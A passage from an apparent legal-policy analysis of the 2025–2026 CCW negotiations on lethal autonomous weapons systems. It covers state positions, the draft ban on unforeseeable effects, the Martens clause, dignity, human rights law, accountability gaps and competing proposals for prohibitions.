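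Membership in the Protocol explains less about states' positions than Türkiye's statement might suggest. Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it, yet it makes one of the clearest arguments for foresight and supports the paragraph on legal reviews that Türkiye wanted to trim. Sri Lanka, also not a party, asked for real-time control. Russia is a party but rejects any common standard. Because Articles 51 and 57 bind Russia, it cannot argue that it never accepted them, so it argues that they are sufficient and leave the method to each state.

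China's 2022 criteria for an acceptable weapon list human control separately from compliance with the rules on attack, so it is unclear whether China thinks those rules already require human control or thinks the requirement has to be added to them.

Parties and non-parties to the Protocol also propose rules together. Reaching Critical Will's list of the Group's 2025 papers includes draft articles that base prohibitions and other measures on IHL. The United States, a non-party, sponsored them with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and five European Union members, all ten of which are parties. Shared security interests, or a shared preference for staying close to existing law, seem to predict these positions better than ratification does.

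Membership does affect some duties, including the legal review of new weapons and how an attacker must handle doubt about a target. Under the Protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are, and a similar presumption protects objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. For example, the radar hunter's library might still include air-traffic radars that an air force shares with a civilian airport. If a crew from a state party does not know who will be using those radars when the munition arrives, it must presume civilian use. A non-party has no treaty duty to do so, although its own rules may include a similar presumption, as the US manual has since 2023. The ICRC describes customary law more cautiously, referring to an assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

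According to the United Nations transcript, the United States said on the morning of 3 September that one reason legal drafting was delicate was that states belong to different treaties. These differences do explain much of the argument over the words "must", "existing" and "applicable", but little of the argument over human control.

### The ban on unforeseeable effects

A rule in the December 2025 text came close to turning the ICRC's argument into law. It prohibited using a LAWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep this rule, by then paragraph 32 of the draft report, and said it reflected the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

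Article 51 of the Protocol describes three kinds of indiscriminate attack. These are attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and attacks with a weapon whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". Paragraph 32 built on the third kind by adding the word "anticipated". The ICRC (2021) had already used both verbs to describe a risk, saying that these weapons raise difficulties "in anticipating and limiting their effects". The draft made that difficulty a ground for prohibition where it cannot be overcome.

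A neighbouring paragraph already banned inherently indiscriminate weapons. That ban would cover a munition that mistakes any strong transmitter for a military radar, wherever it flies. It would not cover an ordinary radar-hunting munition, because its crew can predict what it will do over open desert. Paragraph 32 covered weapons that are lawful in some settings but not in others. If buildings reflected radar signals in ways that made the ordinary munition erratic in towns, paragraph 32 would have forbidden its use there.

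The ICRC would put some whole classes of weapon under the stricter ban. It says that weapons whose machine learning changes how they work after activation, and complex swarms with emergent behaviour, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. Part of its reasoning about swarms is that their performance can be known only as a probability distribution. That alone seems insufficient, because artillery officers also work with probabilities, and the law requires them to assess expected harm rather than certain harm. If tests show a 2 per cent chance of a stray strike that would kill ten people, a commander can weigh that risk. The ICRC's case is strongest against weapons that rewrite their own targeting rules after testing, because the test results no longer describe them and the commander has no estimate of harm to weigh.

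The United States objected that paragraph 32 was unclear and that it duplicated a later paragraph requiring compliance with IHL. On 2 September it said that it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting, but did not support "creating a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions". Lawyers tend to assume that every clause in a text has an effect, so a court or a critic might read a ban meant only to repeat existing law as a wider one.

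The complaint about clarity also has some merit. As drafted, the ban applied unless effects could be both anticipated and limited. Suppose an erratic munition searches a fenced desert range where the only objects are enemy vehicles. Nobody can anticipate which vehicle it will hit, but the fence limits the harm. The phrase "as required by IHL" probably exempts this use, because it makes no legal difference which enemy vehicle is hit. But readers have to work that out, and referring to effects on civilians would have been clearer.

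The whole December text was provisional, so the rule's inclusion did not mean that governments had accepted it. The rule remained in the text into the final week because its supporters saw it as a link between general IHL and the practical measures, and because the United States disputed the form of the ban more than the ideas behind it. On 3 September Peru asked to keep the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33 as they were.

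According to the United Nations transcript, Russia asked that afternoon to replace "it is prohibited" in the paragraph with "must not be used", and called the change a matter of style. Norway accepted that the two phrases mean more or less the same thing, but it wanted a plain prohibition, as did Switzerland, Austria, Cuba, Panama and Peru. Russia then asked to add a passage from the Group's 2019 report about considering risks during design, testing and deployment, including the risk of losing control of the system. The United States said that it had significant changes to propose to paragraphs 32 and 33, which overlapped with others. In den Bosch set both paragraphs aside.

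The ban in paragraph 32 seems to have disappeared within a day. On Thursday, legal reviews were in paragraph 38 and mission parameters in 37(d), but Türkiye cited them in its statement on Friday as 37 and 36(d). An earlier paragraph must have been deleted, or two must have been merged. Paragraph 32 is the most likely to have disappeared, because the United States had opposed it as a separate ban and had only asked to reword the next paragraph.

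The public record does not show who insisted on this deletion either. The procedure may have mattered as much as any delegation's intentions. Russia wanted a longer paragraph and the United States doubted that it should be included at all, so with a day left, deleting it was the easiest option for both to accept. Pakistan had warned in March that this could happen, recalling a night in 2023 when tired delegations deleted almost everything.

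The deletion does not make such weapons lawful. Article 51 still binds its parties, including Russia and China, and the ICRC regards the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law that binds everyone else. The ICRC has nevertheless kept asking for an express rule. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that unpredictable autonomous weapons were one of two categories the ICRC wanted banned. Opponents can ask why it needs a new ban on something it considers already illegal. Its answer, that developers and commanders need to know where the limit lies, is a fair reason for a rule but also an admission that the present law leaves room for doubt.

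The United States objected that existing prohibitions already cover what paragraph 32 would have banned. It thereby came close to conceding that using a weapon with unforeseeable and unlimited effects is unlawful today, so its objection may be useful evidence for states outside the Protocol. Türkiye made no similar statement about the paragraph.

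## Humanity, human rights and accountability as further legal grounds

According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegation told the Group on 1 September 2026 that autonomous weapons raise questions beyond the rules on attack, such as state responsibility and the Martens clause. Other governments appeal to human rights law or human dignity. These arguments matter most where the rules on attack give little reason to object, for example when an autonomous weapon hunts enemy soldiers in a desert, its users can foresee what it will do, and no civilian is within reach. Anyone who thinks a machine should still not choose which soldier dies has to rely on some other law or ask for a new one.

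### What the Martens clause adds

The Martens clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates disagreed over whether an occupying army could treat inhabitants who fought back as criminals. Martens proposed a declaration that international law would still protect people in cases the new treaty did not cover. Additional Protocol I and the preamble of the CCW contain later versions. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS repeated the CCW's version, which derives this protection from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

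Governments disagree about whether humanity and conscience add anything to custom. On the weak reading, the Martens Clause only rules out the argument that whatever treaties do not forbid is allowed, so someone who thinks a weapon is unlawful must still point to a customary rule against it. Britain argued this before the International Court of Justice in 1995, in the case on nuclear weapons. Russia went further in the same case, arguing that modern treaties had made the clause redundant. In its 2019 paper on autonomous weapons, Russia said that humanity and public conscience could not alone justify restricting a type of weapon.

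On the strong reading, humanity and conscience are independent tests, and a weapon that fails them can be unlawful even if no specific rule mentions it. The Holy See comes close to this view. In 2024 it described growing public concern about the ethics of these weapons as a "conscience publique" that governments cannot ignore, using the French words of the 1899 text. Brazil told the Group in 2018 that the clause was a keystone of IHL. That description gives the clause weight but does not imply that it bans anything.

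Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argued that autonomous weapons threaten both humanity and public conscience, and described the clause as creating a legal obligation to take ethical concerns into account. This obligation is weaker than a ban, because a defence ministry could comply by holding an ethics review and concluding that its weapon was acceptable.

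Austria mostly argues for new law. When it hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024, its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said that the decision on who lives and who dies must stay with humans. A state can hold this view without believing that the Martens Clause of 1899 already requires human control.

Courts have not adopted the strong reading. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, but did not conclude from it that nuclear weapons are always unlawful. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that humanity and public conscience are not independent sources of law, because states' practice does not support that. But it said judges should use them to interpret a rule of IHL when the rule is imprecise.

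The tribunal's approach seems the most defensible, because it gives the clause's words some effect without letting judges make law from their own consciences. It could also help settle whether the radar hunter's crew must choose a munition with a jam-resistant link when one is available. Principles of humanity support the answer that protects civilians better, but they would not make the ordinary munition illegal everywhere.

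The strong reading also faces the practical problem of finding out what the public conscience dictates. Polls are the obvious method, but their results depend on the question asked. Someone may oppose "killer robots" and still approve of an automatic gun that protects a ship's crew from missiles. Votes in the General Assembly measure what governments think, and governments disagree. Public opinion is still relevant, since it was one reason states banned anti-personnel mines, but they did so by treaty.

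Armenia told the Group on 1 September that it attached particular importance to the clause, which was then in paragraph 30 of the draft. The clause probably remained in the final report, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions. Removing the paragraph would not change the clause's legal effect, because every CCW party has already accepted the preamble.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity is about how a person is killed, so it would apply even if the weapon never hit a civilian. An autonomous weapon that targets people attacks whoever matches a pattern of heat, shape or movement, without anyone having considered that person or had the chance to spare them. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may lawfully shoot but can also decide not to, a decision the weapon cannot make. Pope Francis made a more general point in June 2024, when he said that human dignity itself depends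 on proper human control over the choices of artificial intelligence. The Holy See's delegation has quoted this statement in the debate on autonomous weapons.

Critics of the dignity argument reply that soldiers have long killed people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew fires at a grid reference and never sees the people it kills, so a sleeping soldier killed by a shell gets no more consideration as a person than one killed by an autonomous drone. IHL does not oblige anyone to show mercy to an enemy who is still fighting. If autonomous weapons killed fewer people by mistake, banning them on grounds of dignity would also lead to more such deaths.

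The reply about artillery has some force, but an artillery crew has at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time, whereas the users of a weapon that searches for people may have decided only what a target looks like. The objection becomes weaker as the users come closer to choosing a particular group of soldiers.

The argument from dignity has a thin legal basis. Dignity appears in human rights treaties and in the rules on how to treat people in an enemy's power, such as the Geneva Conventions' ban on outrages upon personal dignity, but not in the rules on attack. The argument therefore supports a new prohibition better than it shows that one already exists. It also mainly concerns weapons that target people. The radar hunter selects vehicles that match its target library, not the soldiers inside them, although it may well kill those soldiers.

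Stop Killer Robots links the treatment of people as data to discrimination. According to the United Nations transcript, it said on 2 September that biased systems can reproduce sexism, racism and ableism, and that the response must include a ban on targeting people. A system trained on images of able-bodied soldiers might mistake a crutch for a rifle. This version of the argument is easier to fit into existing law, because the person with the crutch may be a civilian, and the error would then also concern the rule of distinction between civilians and combatants.

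### The missing reference to ethics

Until the last week of the talks, the draft's measure on the chain of command called for states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, supported keeping this wording so that a human would assess ethics as well as legal compliance. Cameroon's delegation wanted the text to take account of ethical risks to ensure responsible use of the technology. The Holy See had gone further in 2021 with a working paper on how to translate ethical concerns into rules.

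Several governments objected to the sentence on the same day, according to the United Nations transcript. Israel found it confusing to combine legal and ethical assessments with the chain of command, and wanted to keep only the first sentence of the measure. China proposed deleting everything after "in particular". Its stated concern was that states understand responsibility and legal obligations differently, but the deletion would also have removed the reference to ethics if the word order had not changed since December. The United States wanted to replace the second half with an assessment of expected death, injury and damage to civilians, and its wording did not mention ethics.

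The United Arab Emirates was flexible about keeping the reference, but asked for a clear distinction between legal obligations and ethical considerations so that nobody could later derive new obligations from the latter. This concern probably best explains why the reference was vulnerable. A commander can ask a lawyer whether an attack is proportionate, but there is no agreed body of rules for judging whether it is ethical. Governments that had spent three years arguing over whether "must" creates obligations were unlikely to want an undefined standard alongside their legal duties.

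The reference seems to have stayed in the text until at least the morning of 3 September. In den Bosch said then that he had split one of the control measures, because some delegations thought its beginning was the most important part, and had kept the rest as a separate sub-paragraph (United Nations transcript). This was almost certainly the chain-of-command measure, because the limit on changing mission parameters moved from (c) to (d) in the same revision. Türkiye still cited that limit as (d) on Friday afternoon, so the separate sub-paragraph probably still existed a few hours before the adoption, with or without the words on ethics.

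No public statement explains the final deletion or identifies who insisted on it. The deletion matters little in practice, because an officer could show "due regard" by thinking briefly about the question. But the phrase called for commanders to consider something besides whether an attack was lawful.

### Human rights law and the right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are parties to the Covenant but not to Additional Protocol I, so critics of autonomous weapons can invoke a human rights treaty against these governments even where they cannot invoke the Protocol. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

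The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said in its General Comment 36 of 2018 that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about responsibility. It said states should not develop or operate such weapons, in war or peace, unless they have established that using them conforms with the right to life and other relevant international law. General comments are not binding, but courts and governments take them seriously as interpretations of the Covenant. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also treated autonomous weapons as a human rights matter.

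The word "unless" makes this a condition, not a ban. Before fielding the weapon, the state has to show that its use would be lawful. This resembles the legal review under Article 36 of the Protocol, but the Committee's requirement applies to every party to the Covenant, covers police forces as well as armies, and concerns the right to life in particular.

The Committee accepts that killing in armed conflict is generally not arbitrary under the Covenant if it complies with IHL, and the International Court of Justice said much the same in 1996. If the radar hunter's crew has obeyed the rules on attack, the Covenant is therefore unlikely to make the strike unlawful. It mainly adds duties before and after the strike, such as considering the right to life during weapons development and investigating suspicious deaths. The United States and Israel also deny that the Covenant applies to their conduct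 abroad, where they would be most likely to use such weapons.

The difference is much greater in police work. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of their status, even when those combatants are not threatening anyone. Police may use lethal force only when a person poses a grave threat and nothing less would stop it. Suppose a government puts an autonomous gun on its border and programs it to fire at anyone who crosses a fence at night. Crossing a fence does not show that someone is about to kill, and the gun cannot negotiate or make an arrest. Even if the gun recognised people perfectly, every killing of a harmless person would violate the right to life.

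The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law. That law requires force to be absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and it also requires precautions and accountability. The ICRC considers such use a real risk even for weapons that governments build for war, because states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse them. A government may also later use weapons it bought for a front line at a border or in a prison.

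### Whether the CCW can deal with human rights

Opponents of mentioning human rights law reply that the CCW covers only armed conflict. The treaty's text supports them. A 2001 amendment to Article 1 extends the Convention to civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Israel told the Group on 1 September that the phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL" risked importing obligations from other legal regimes, and asked for a reference to applicable IHL alone.

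Several delegations answered that the law of armed conflict is wider than IHL. Bangladesh listed the law on the use of force, state responsibility, human rights obligations and international criminal law, and said that naming them would not expand anyone's obligations. Ukraine added the law of the sea, air and outer space, and pointed out that Article 36 of the Protocol already requires states to check new weapons against all applicable international law. Norway thought Israel's worry was misplaced because the word "applicable" limits the reference to law that already governs the situation.

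The objection about scope is convincing for police use, since a CCW protocol would not govern how police use a weapon during a riot, but it is less convincing for transfers. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers forbids its parties to transfer those weapons to anyone, in peace or war, so it keeps them from police as well as armies. A similar protocol on some autonomous weapons could reduce the danger that worries the ICRC without regulating police work.

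The UN General Assembly has no such limit on its subject matter. In its resolution of December 2025, it affirmed that the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law all apply in relation to autonomous weapons. The resolution does not specify how they apply, but it refers to human rights law more clearly than any of the Geneva drafts.

On 1 September the United States proposed, as a compromise, that the paragraph on lawful use refer to the rules of "international law applicable in armed conflict". Britain noted that this matched the Convention's preamble. Australia said the phrase would also cover other legal frameworks, such as state responsibility, and Norway thought it would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. Israel, which wanted to keep other legal regimes out, said it could consider the phrase positively. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security,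 speaking also for Utrecht University, said the wording would not prejudge states' different views on which law applies.

Accounts conflict on what the Group finally adopted. Human Rights Watch says the final report narrows the scope from all international law to IHL. But In den Bosch told the Group on 3 September that he had brought the paragraph into line with the Convention's preamble (United Nations transcript). He used the preamble's phrase again when he presented the report a week after its adoption (United Nations transcript).

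His account is the better evidence of the wording, because he drafted the text and used the phrase before and after its adoption. Human Rights Watch may be describing the effect of the report as a whole, since much of it concerns IHL. The organization is right that the scope shrank, because the summer drafts referred to all applicable international law. The new phrase still allows Norway to include human rights law and Israel to exclude it. Neither reading covers police use. Human Rights Watch did not expect the report to refer explicitly to human rights law, having said on 1 September that such references could wait for treaty negotiations.

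### Who answers for a strike that nobody intended

Suppose a crew launches the radar hunter over ten square kilometres for 15 minutes. Intelligence officers have reported an air-defence radar there, the maps show no village or clinic, and the munition identified its target correctly in 98 per cent of tests. After ten minutes, the munition dives into a truck carrying a civilian weather radar and kills the three technicians inside. The month before, an engineer had loosened the matching rules in a software update because the enemy had begun to vary its radar signals. The army's lawyers had reviewed only the earlier version. Nobody wanted to kill the technicians or knew they were there.

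The strike is easy to attribute to a state. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and the crew launched the munition as part of those forces. This holds even though the software chose the truck. But the state has to compensate the families only if it broke a rule. The duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible, and the crew may have done that. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target excuses the state.

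The families' best argument may be that Article 36 required the state, if it is a party to the Protocol, to review an update that affected what the munition would attack. A provision in the rolling text would have made this explicit, but it was dropped in the final week. Even a good claim might fail, because courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. The technicians' own government would therefore probably have to bring the claim.

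Criminal law is harder to apply. Sri Lanka argued on 1 September that liability for war crimes depends on a person's intent and knowledge, and that attributing an algorithm's failure to a commander is exceptionally difficult if control is merely technical. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes intentionally directing attacks against civilians a war crime, but the crew thought it was attacking a radar. Some courts have also convicted people who recklessly disregarded a risk to civilians, but a crew that studied the map and trusted a 98 per cent success rate was hardly reckless.

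On these figures, a crew that launches one munition expects it to work, but a general who approves 300 launches in a campaign should expect about six errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. The general knows that some munition will hit the wrong object, but not which one, and has not directed an attack at civilians. The crew that launches that munition chooses to do so without knowing that it will go wrong. Neither the general nor the crew has the combination of intent and knowledge that the crime requires.

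Command responsibility does not fill the gap. Under this doctrine, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about. It does not apply here because the crew has not committed a crime and a munition cannot commit one. But if a commander learned of repeated errors and kept ordering launches near civilians, those orders might themselves be unlawful.

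The engineer is also unlikely to be a war criminal. A court might hold the manufacturer liable for a careless update, but American law, for example, often protects contractors who built military equipment to government-approved specifications. It is therefore possible that no court will find anyone at fault for the three civilians' deaths.

Critics describe this as the accountability gap. Panama told the Group that human control is needed to determine who would be legally responsible if one of these weapons violated IHL. In a March statement, Stop Killer Robots (2026) insisted that chains of command must always be human. With more human control, someone would have had to look at the truck before the strike, and a court could ask whether they had looked properly.

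Governments that see no accountability gap argue that people decide to develop, buy and launch these weapons, so the ordinary rules on responsibility apply to those people. Israel regards existing IHL as sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. Britain said the draft paragraphs on control reflect how people already maintain legal accountability for a system. On 2 September the United States objected to the phrase "object of attack by LAWS", arguing that these weapons are not persons and cannot attack anyone. It wanted "by means of LAWS", which leaves a person as the attacker.

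They can also point out that strikes by people leave similar gaps in accountability. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military found that its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted nobody. Criminal law excuses many fatal mistakes in war, so it would be odd to demand that every accident with an autonomous weapon end in a conviction.

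The comparison only partly supports those governments. After Kunduz, investigators could identify the people who had misread the target, and the army could discipline them. With the weather truck, no person misidentified anything at the time of the strike. The causes are spread among an engineer, a test team, a lawyer and a crew, each of whom may have acted reasonably. Autonomous weapons did not create the gap in criminal law, but they probably widen it, and they make it harder to hold people to account through lesser measures such as military discipline. Whether that supports a treaty depends on the remedy. A rule requiring a new legal review after significant updates would have made someone answerable for the strike without requiring anyone to approve it.

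### What the agreed text settles

States have agreed since 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The December 2025 draft added that states, parties to conflicts and individuals remain responsible at all times "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", throughout the weapon's life cycle. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle. Pakistan said in September that it was important for the text to also capture states' responsibility for the consequences of those decisions.

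Under the principle, the army cannot tell the technicians' families that the software made the decision. But the principle does not establish that any person made a wrongful decision. A government can sincerely accept it and still conclude that the engineer, the lawyers and the crew all did their jobs. This is probably why delegations that disagree about nearly everything else in the debate can support the principle.

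The paragraph on investigations was more contentious because it imposed a duty on governments. Under the December draft, states had to ensure effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of IHL. On 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia called this an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and asked for the paragraph to be deleted. It objected to the word "must" and thought neighbouring paragraphs already covered the subject. Pakistan replied that the mechanisms were explicitly internal, that each state could design its own, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

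In den Bosch first limited the paragraph to a state's own use of these weapons. In the next day's draft, he cut it to what he considered essential, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". A short version probably remained, since Human Rights Watch does not list the paragraph among the deletions.

Pakistan had warned the Group that individual accountability and effective investigation would be impossible without traceability and explainability, which the final report omits. In the truck case, the army could question the crew and compare the two versions of the software, but without a record from the munition it could not establish whether the update had caused the error.

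## What each group of states would prohibit or restrict

Most bans that governments have proposed would still allow the radar hunter, because it attacks equipment, its crew can recall it while the radio works, and it does not change its own targeting rules. Governments disagree about the conditions for using such a weapon, and about whether using one that fires at people could be acceptable under any conditions.

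### One shape, different contents

Many proposals follow a two-tier approach. They would prohibit some autonomous weapons, however carefully a commander would use them, and restrict the use of all others, for example by limiting the area a weapon may search. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, Switzerland said it would judge the draft report partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others".

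A week later, Spain told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report followed this approach and that all delegations had come to accept it. France agreed that the report confirmed the approach. Cuba, according to the same United Nations transcript, listed the approach among the things the report lacked. The report's remaining prohibitions seem to cover only what IHL already forbids, such as inherently indiscriminate weapons, so Cuba's complaint makes sense if the approach requires a new ban.

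The wording of the prohibitions seems to have softened too. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that use "must". These paragraphs probably contained the main surviving prohibitions. Russia had asked for "must not be used" the day before and apparently got it. The Group had already used that phrase in its 2019 report, so after three years of drafting, the wording on this point was roughly the same as at the start.

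For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) held confidential interviews with diplomats from every UN regional group. They found that governments weigh much finer distinctions than they express in the talks, where the debate can look like a simple choice for or against a treaty. Some of these distinctions appear in the written proposals.

### Banning what is already illegal

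In March 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Poland joined them in a later revision, according to UNODA's list of that year's papers. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as sponsors, and Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025.

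Under Article 1, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to conduct attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Hardly any real weapon would fall under these bans. The second would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten, although Article 4 would forbid commanders to order those nine attacks if they foresaw the harm. The last ban probably covers even fewer weapons, because the United States holds that people are responsible for the weapons they launch.

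Article 1 also contains a more demanding rule, that states may develop autonomous weapons only if their effects can be anticipated and controlled as distinction and proportionality require. This is close to the ban on unforeseeable effects that the United States opposed in September 2026 as a new prohibition, but it applies earlier, during development. The United States apparently accepts the rule as an explanation of existing law but not as an addition to it, since Article 7 says the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". In a 2024 submission, the United States said that states should articulate how IHL applies to these weapons specifically, and presented the draft articles as a way to do this.

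The draft articles address the human role through conditions on use, and none of their bans depends on human control. A combatant who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the functions perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. If the radar hunter's crew had time to send a reconnaissance drone first, that would count against an immediate launch. Article 5 can also favour autonomy, since commanders may need to consider an autonomous weapon when using one would be a feasible precaution. The articles cover design, development, deployment and use, but not transfers to other states.

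Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, acknowledged that a revised version of the paper combined prohibitions with other measures. A government can therefore support both tiers without agreeing to any new ban.

### Banning what people cannot control

France and Germany use human control to decide which weapons to ban. In a July 2022 paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, they proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate the rest so that people keep appropriate control, but they did not specify how much control that requires. The word "completely" makes the ban very narrow, since few armies want a weapon that none of their officers commands. The radar hunter would be regulated, not banned, because officers choose its area, time limit and target library.

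Both governments have since concentrated on regulation. They were among the eleven European sponsors of the 2025 paper on the human element listed by Reaching Critical Will. The subjects that France wanted the Group to take up after September 2026 included accountability and reviews of modified weapons, but not a further ban.

A group of eleven states asks for more in *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). Seven are Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay), and the other four are Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Colombia, Palestine and Peru had joined by 2023. According to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva (2022), the draft would ban weapons that humans cannot control or that do not comply with IHL. For all others, states would have to ensure "that meaningful human control is retained" throughout the life cycle.

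Suppose an officer, acting on orders, launches 200 drones that coordinate their own attacks, which nobody can predict or stop. The drones are within a chain of command, so France and Germany might only regulate them. The cross-regional draft would probably ban them, because nobody can control them in practice.

In September 2026 the Philippines, Colombia and Panama called for negotiations, and Panama wanted a protocol with specific prohibitions. Peru wanted to specify which systems to prohibit and which to regulate, but stressed that the differences between states should not be ignored. Argentina has become more cautious. According to Stop Killer Robots' (2024) summary of its 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, Argentina asked for "significant human control" over a weapon's critical functions, but also for a balance between "defensive needs and humanitarian protection".

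Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists its proposal for an international legal instrument, and Pakistan followed a year later with a paper on the elements of such an instrument. Its more recent statements focus mainly on whether people can foresee what a weapon will do and act on it. When some delegations objected in March 2026 that human control does not appear in IHL, Pakistan replied, as Varella reported, that what matters is whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of the 21st century. Pakistan therefore wants a new rule where the law has a gap, while the American-led group wants to explain the existing rules.

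China's ban would be very narrow. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted a short protocol against the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A country could build such a weapon and hold it in reserve in case a rival used one first. In 2022 China described an "unacceptable" weapon as, among other things, impossible to stop, so adding an off switch could be enough to exempt a weapon from the ban. In September 2026 China told the preparatory meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the Convention, but did not specify what those rules should ban.

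| Proposal | Weapons banned | Stages covered | Where human control enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-led draft articles | Those that can never comply with IHL | Design, development and use | As a condition of use, through command and good-faith reliance |
| French and German approach | Those completely outside human control and a chain of command | The weapons as such | In the ban and as a condition of use |
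| Draft Protocol VI | Those that people cannot control or that do not comply with IHL | The weapons as such, with control over the life cycle | In the ban and as a condition of use |
| China | Those with the five "unacceptable" features | Use, according to its 2018 statement | In the ban and in its criteria for acceptable weapons |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Those that cannot comply with IHL, and any use with unforeseeable effects | Use, manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer | As a condition of use |

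### Making and selling the weapons

The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS had a paragraph on manufacture and transfer, which In den Bosch cut before the final day. Its one exception let states keep the minimum number of unlawful weapons needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but they had to destroy them afterwards. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has a similar exception. The paragraph did not cover development, although another paragraph asked states to take the prohibitions into account when designing and developing weapons.

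Armenia would have liked the revised draft to address transfers and the risk of diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the intended buyer. Türkiye, by contrast, recorded on 4 September that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require states to share source code or training data. A week later, India also warned against impeding legitimate research and stigmatising new technologies.

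Even for a weapon that can never be used lawfully, a ban on use may not be enough, because it applies only when someone who already owns the weapon wants to fire it. A government could obey the ban in every war and still sell the weapon to a less scrupulous buyer, unless another treaty or its own export laws stopped the sale.

### Weapons that target people

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further, because it would forbid weapons that an army could sometimes use lawfully. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a ban on developing and using LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The words "presence, proximity or contact" come from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

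The proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so it would still apply if an army added human shapes to an anti-tank weapon's target library. The ban does not cover the radar hunter, which looks for vehicles, even if the strike kills the people inside.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of IHL violations. A tank usually remains a lawful target until it is destroyed or captured, but a soldier can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. For example, an autonomous gun with a thermal camera might wound an enemy soldier, who drops their rifle and crawls away, unable to fight. The camera still detects a warm, moving human shape, so the gun fires again. The ICRC also warns that such use could violate the rule against denying quarter,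 which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It supports a ban on such use partly because it is also concerned about police using these weapons.

In 2021, ten states supported a new protocol that would prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons as well as fully autonomous ones. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), they were Palestine, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and seven Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay). When the Philippines submitted the cross-regional draft in 2022, its ambassador, Evan Garcia, objected to reducing people to "mere data sets", but the mission's summary of the bans did not mention weapons that target people.

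Neither the December 2025 text nor the July 2026 draft included the ban, but the ICRC still called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that, by 4 September, had backed negotiations based on the Group's recent drafts. Supporters of the ban therefore seem willing to argue for it during treaty negotiations instead of making it a condition for starting them.

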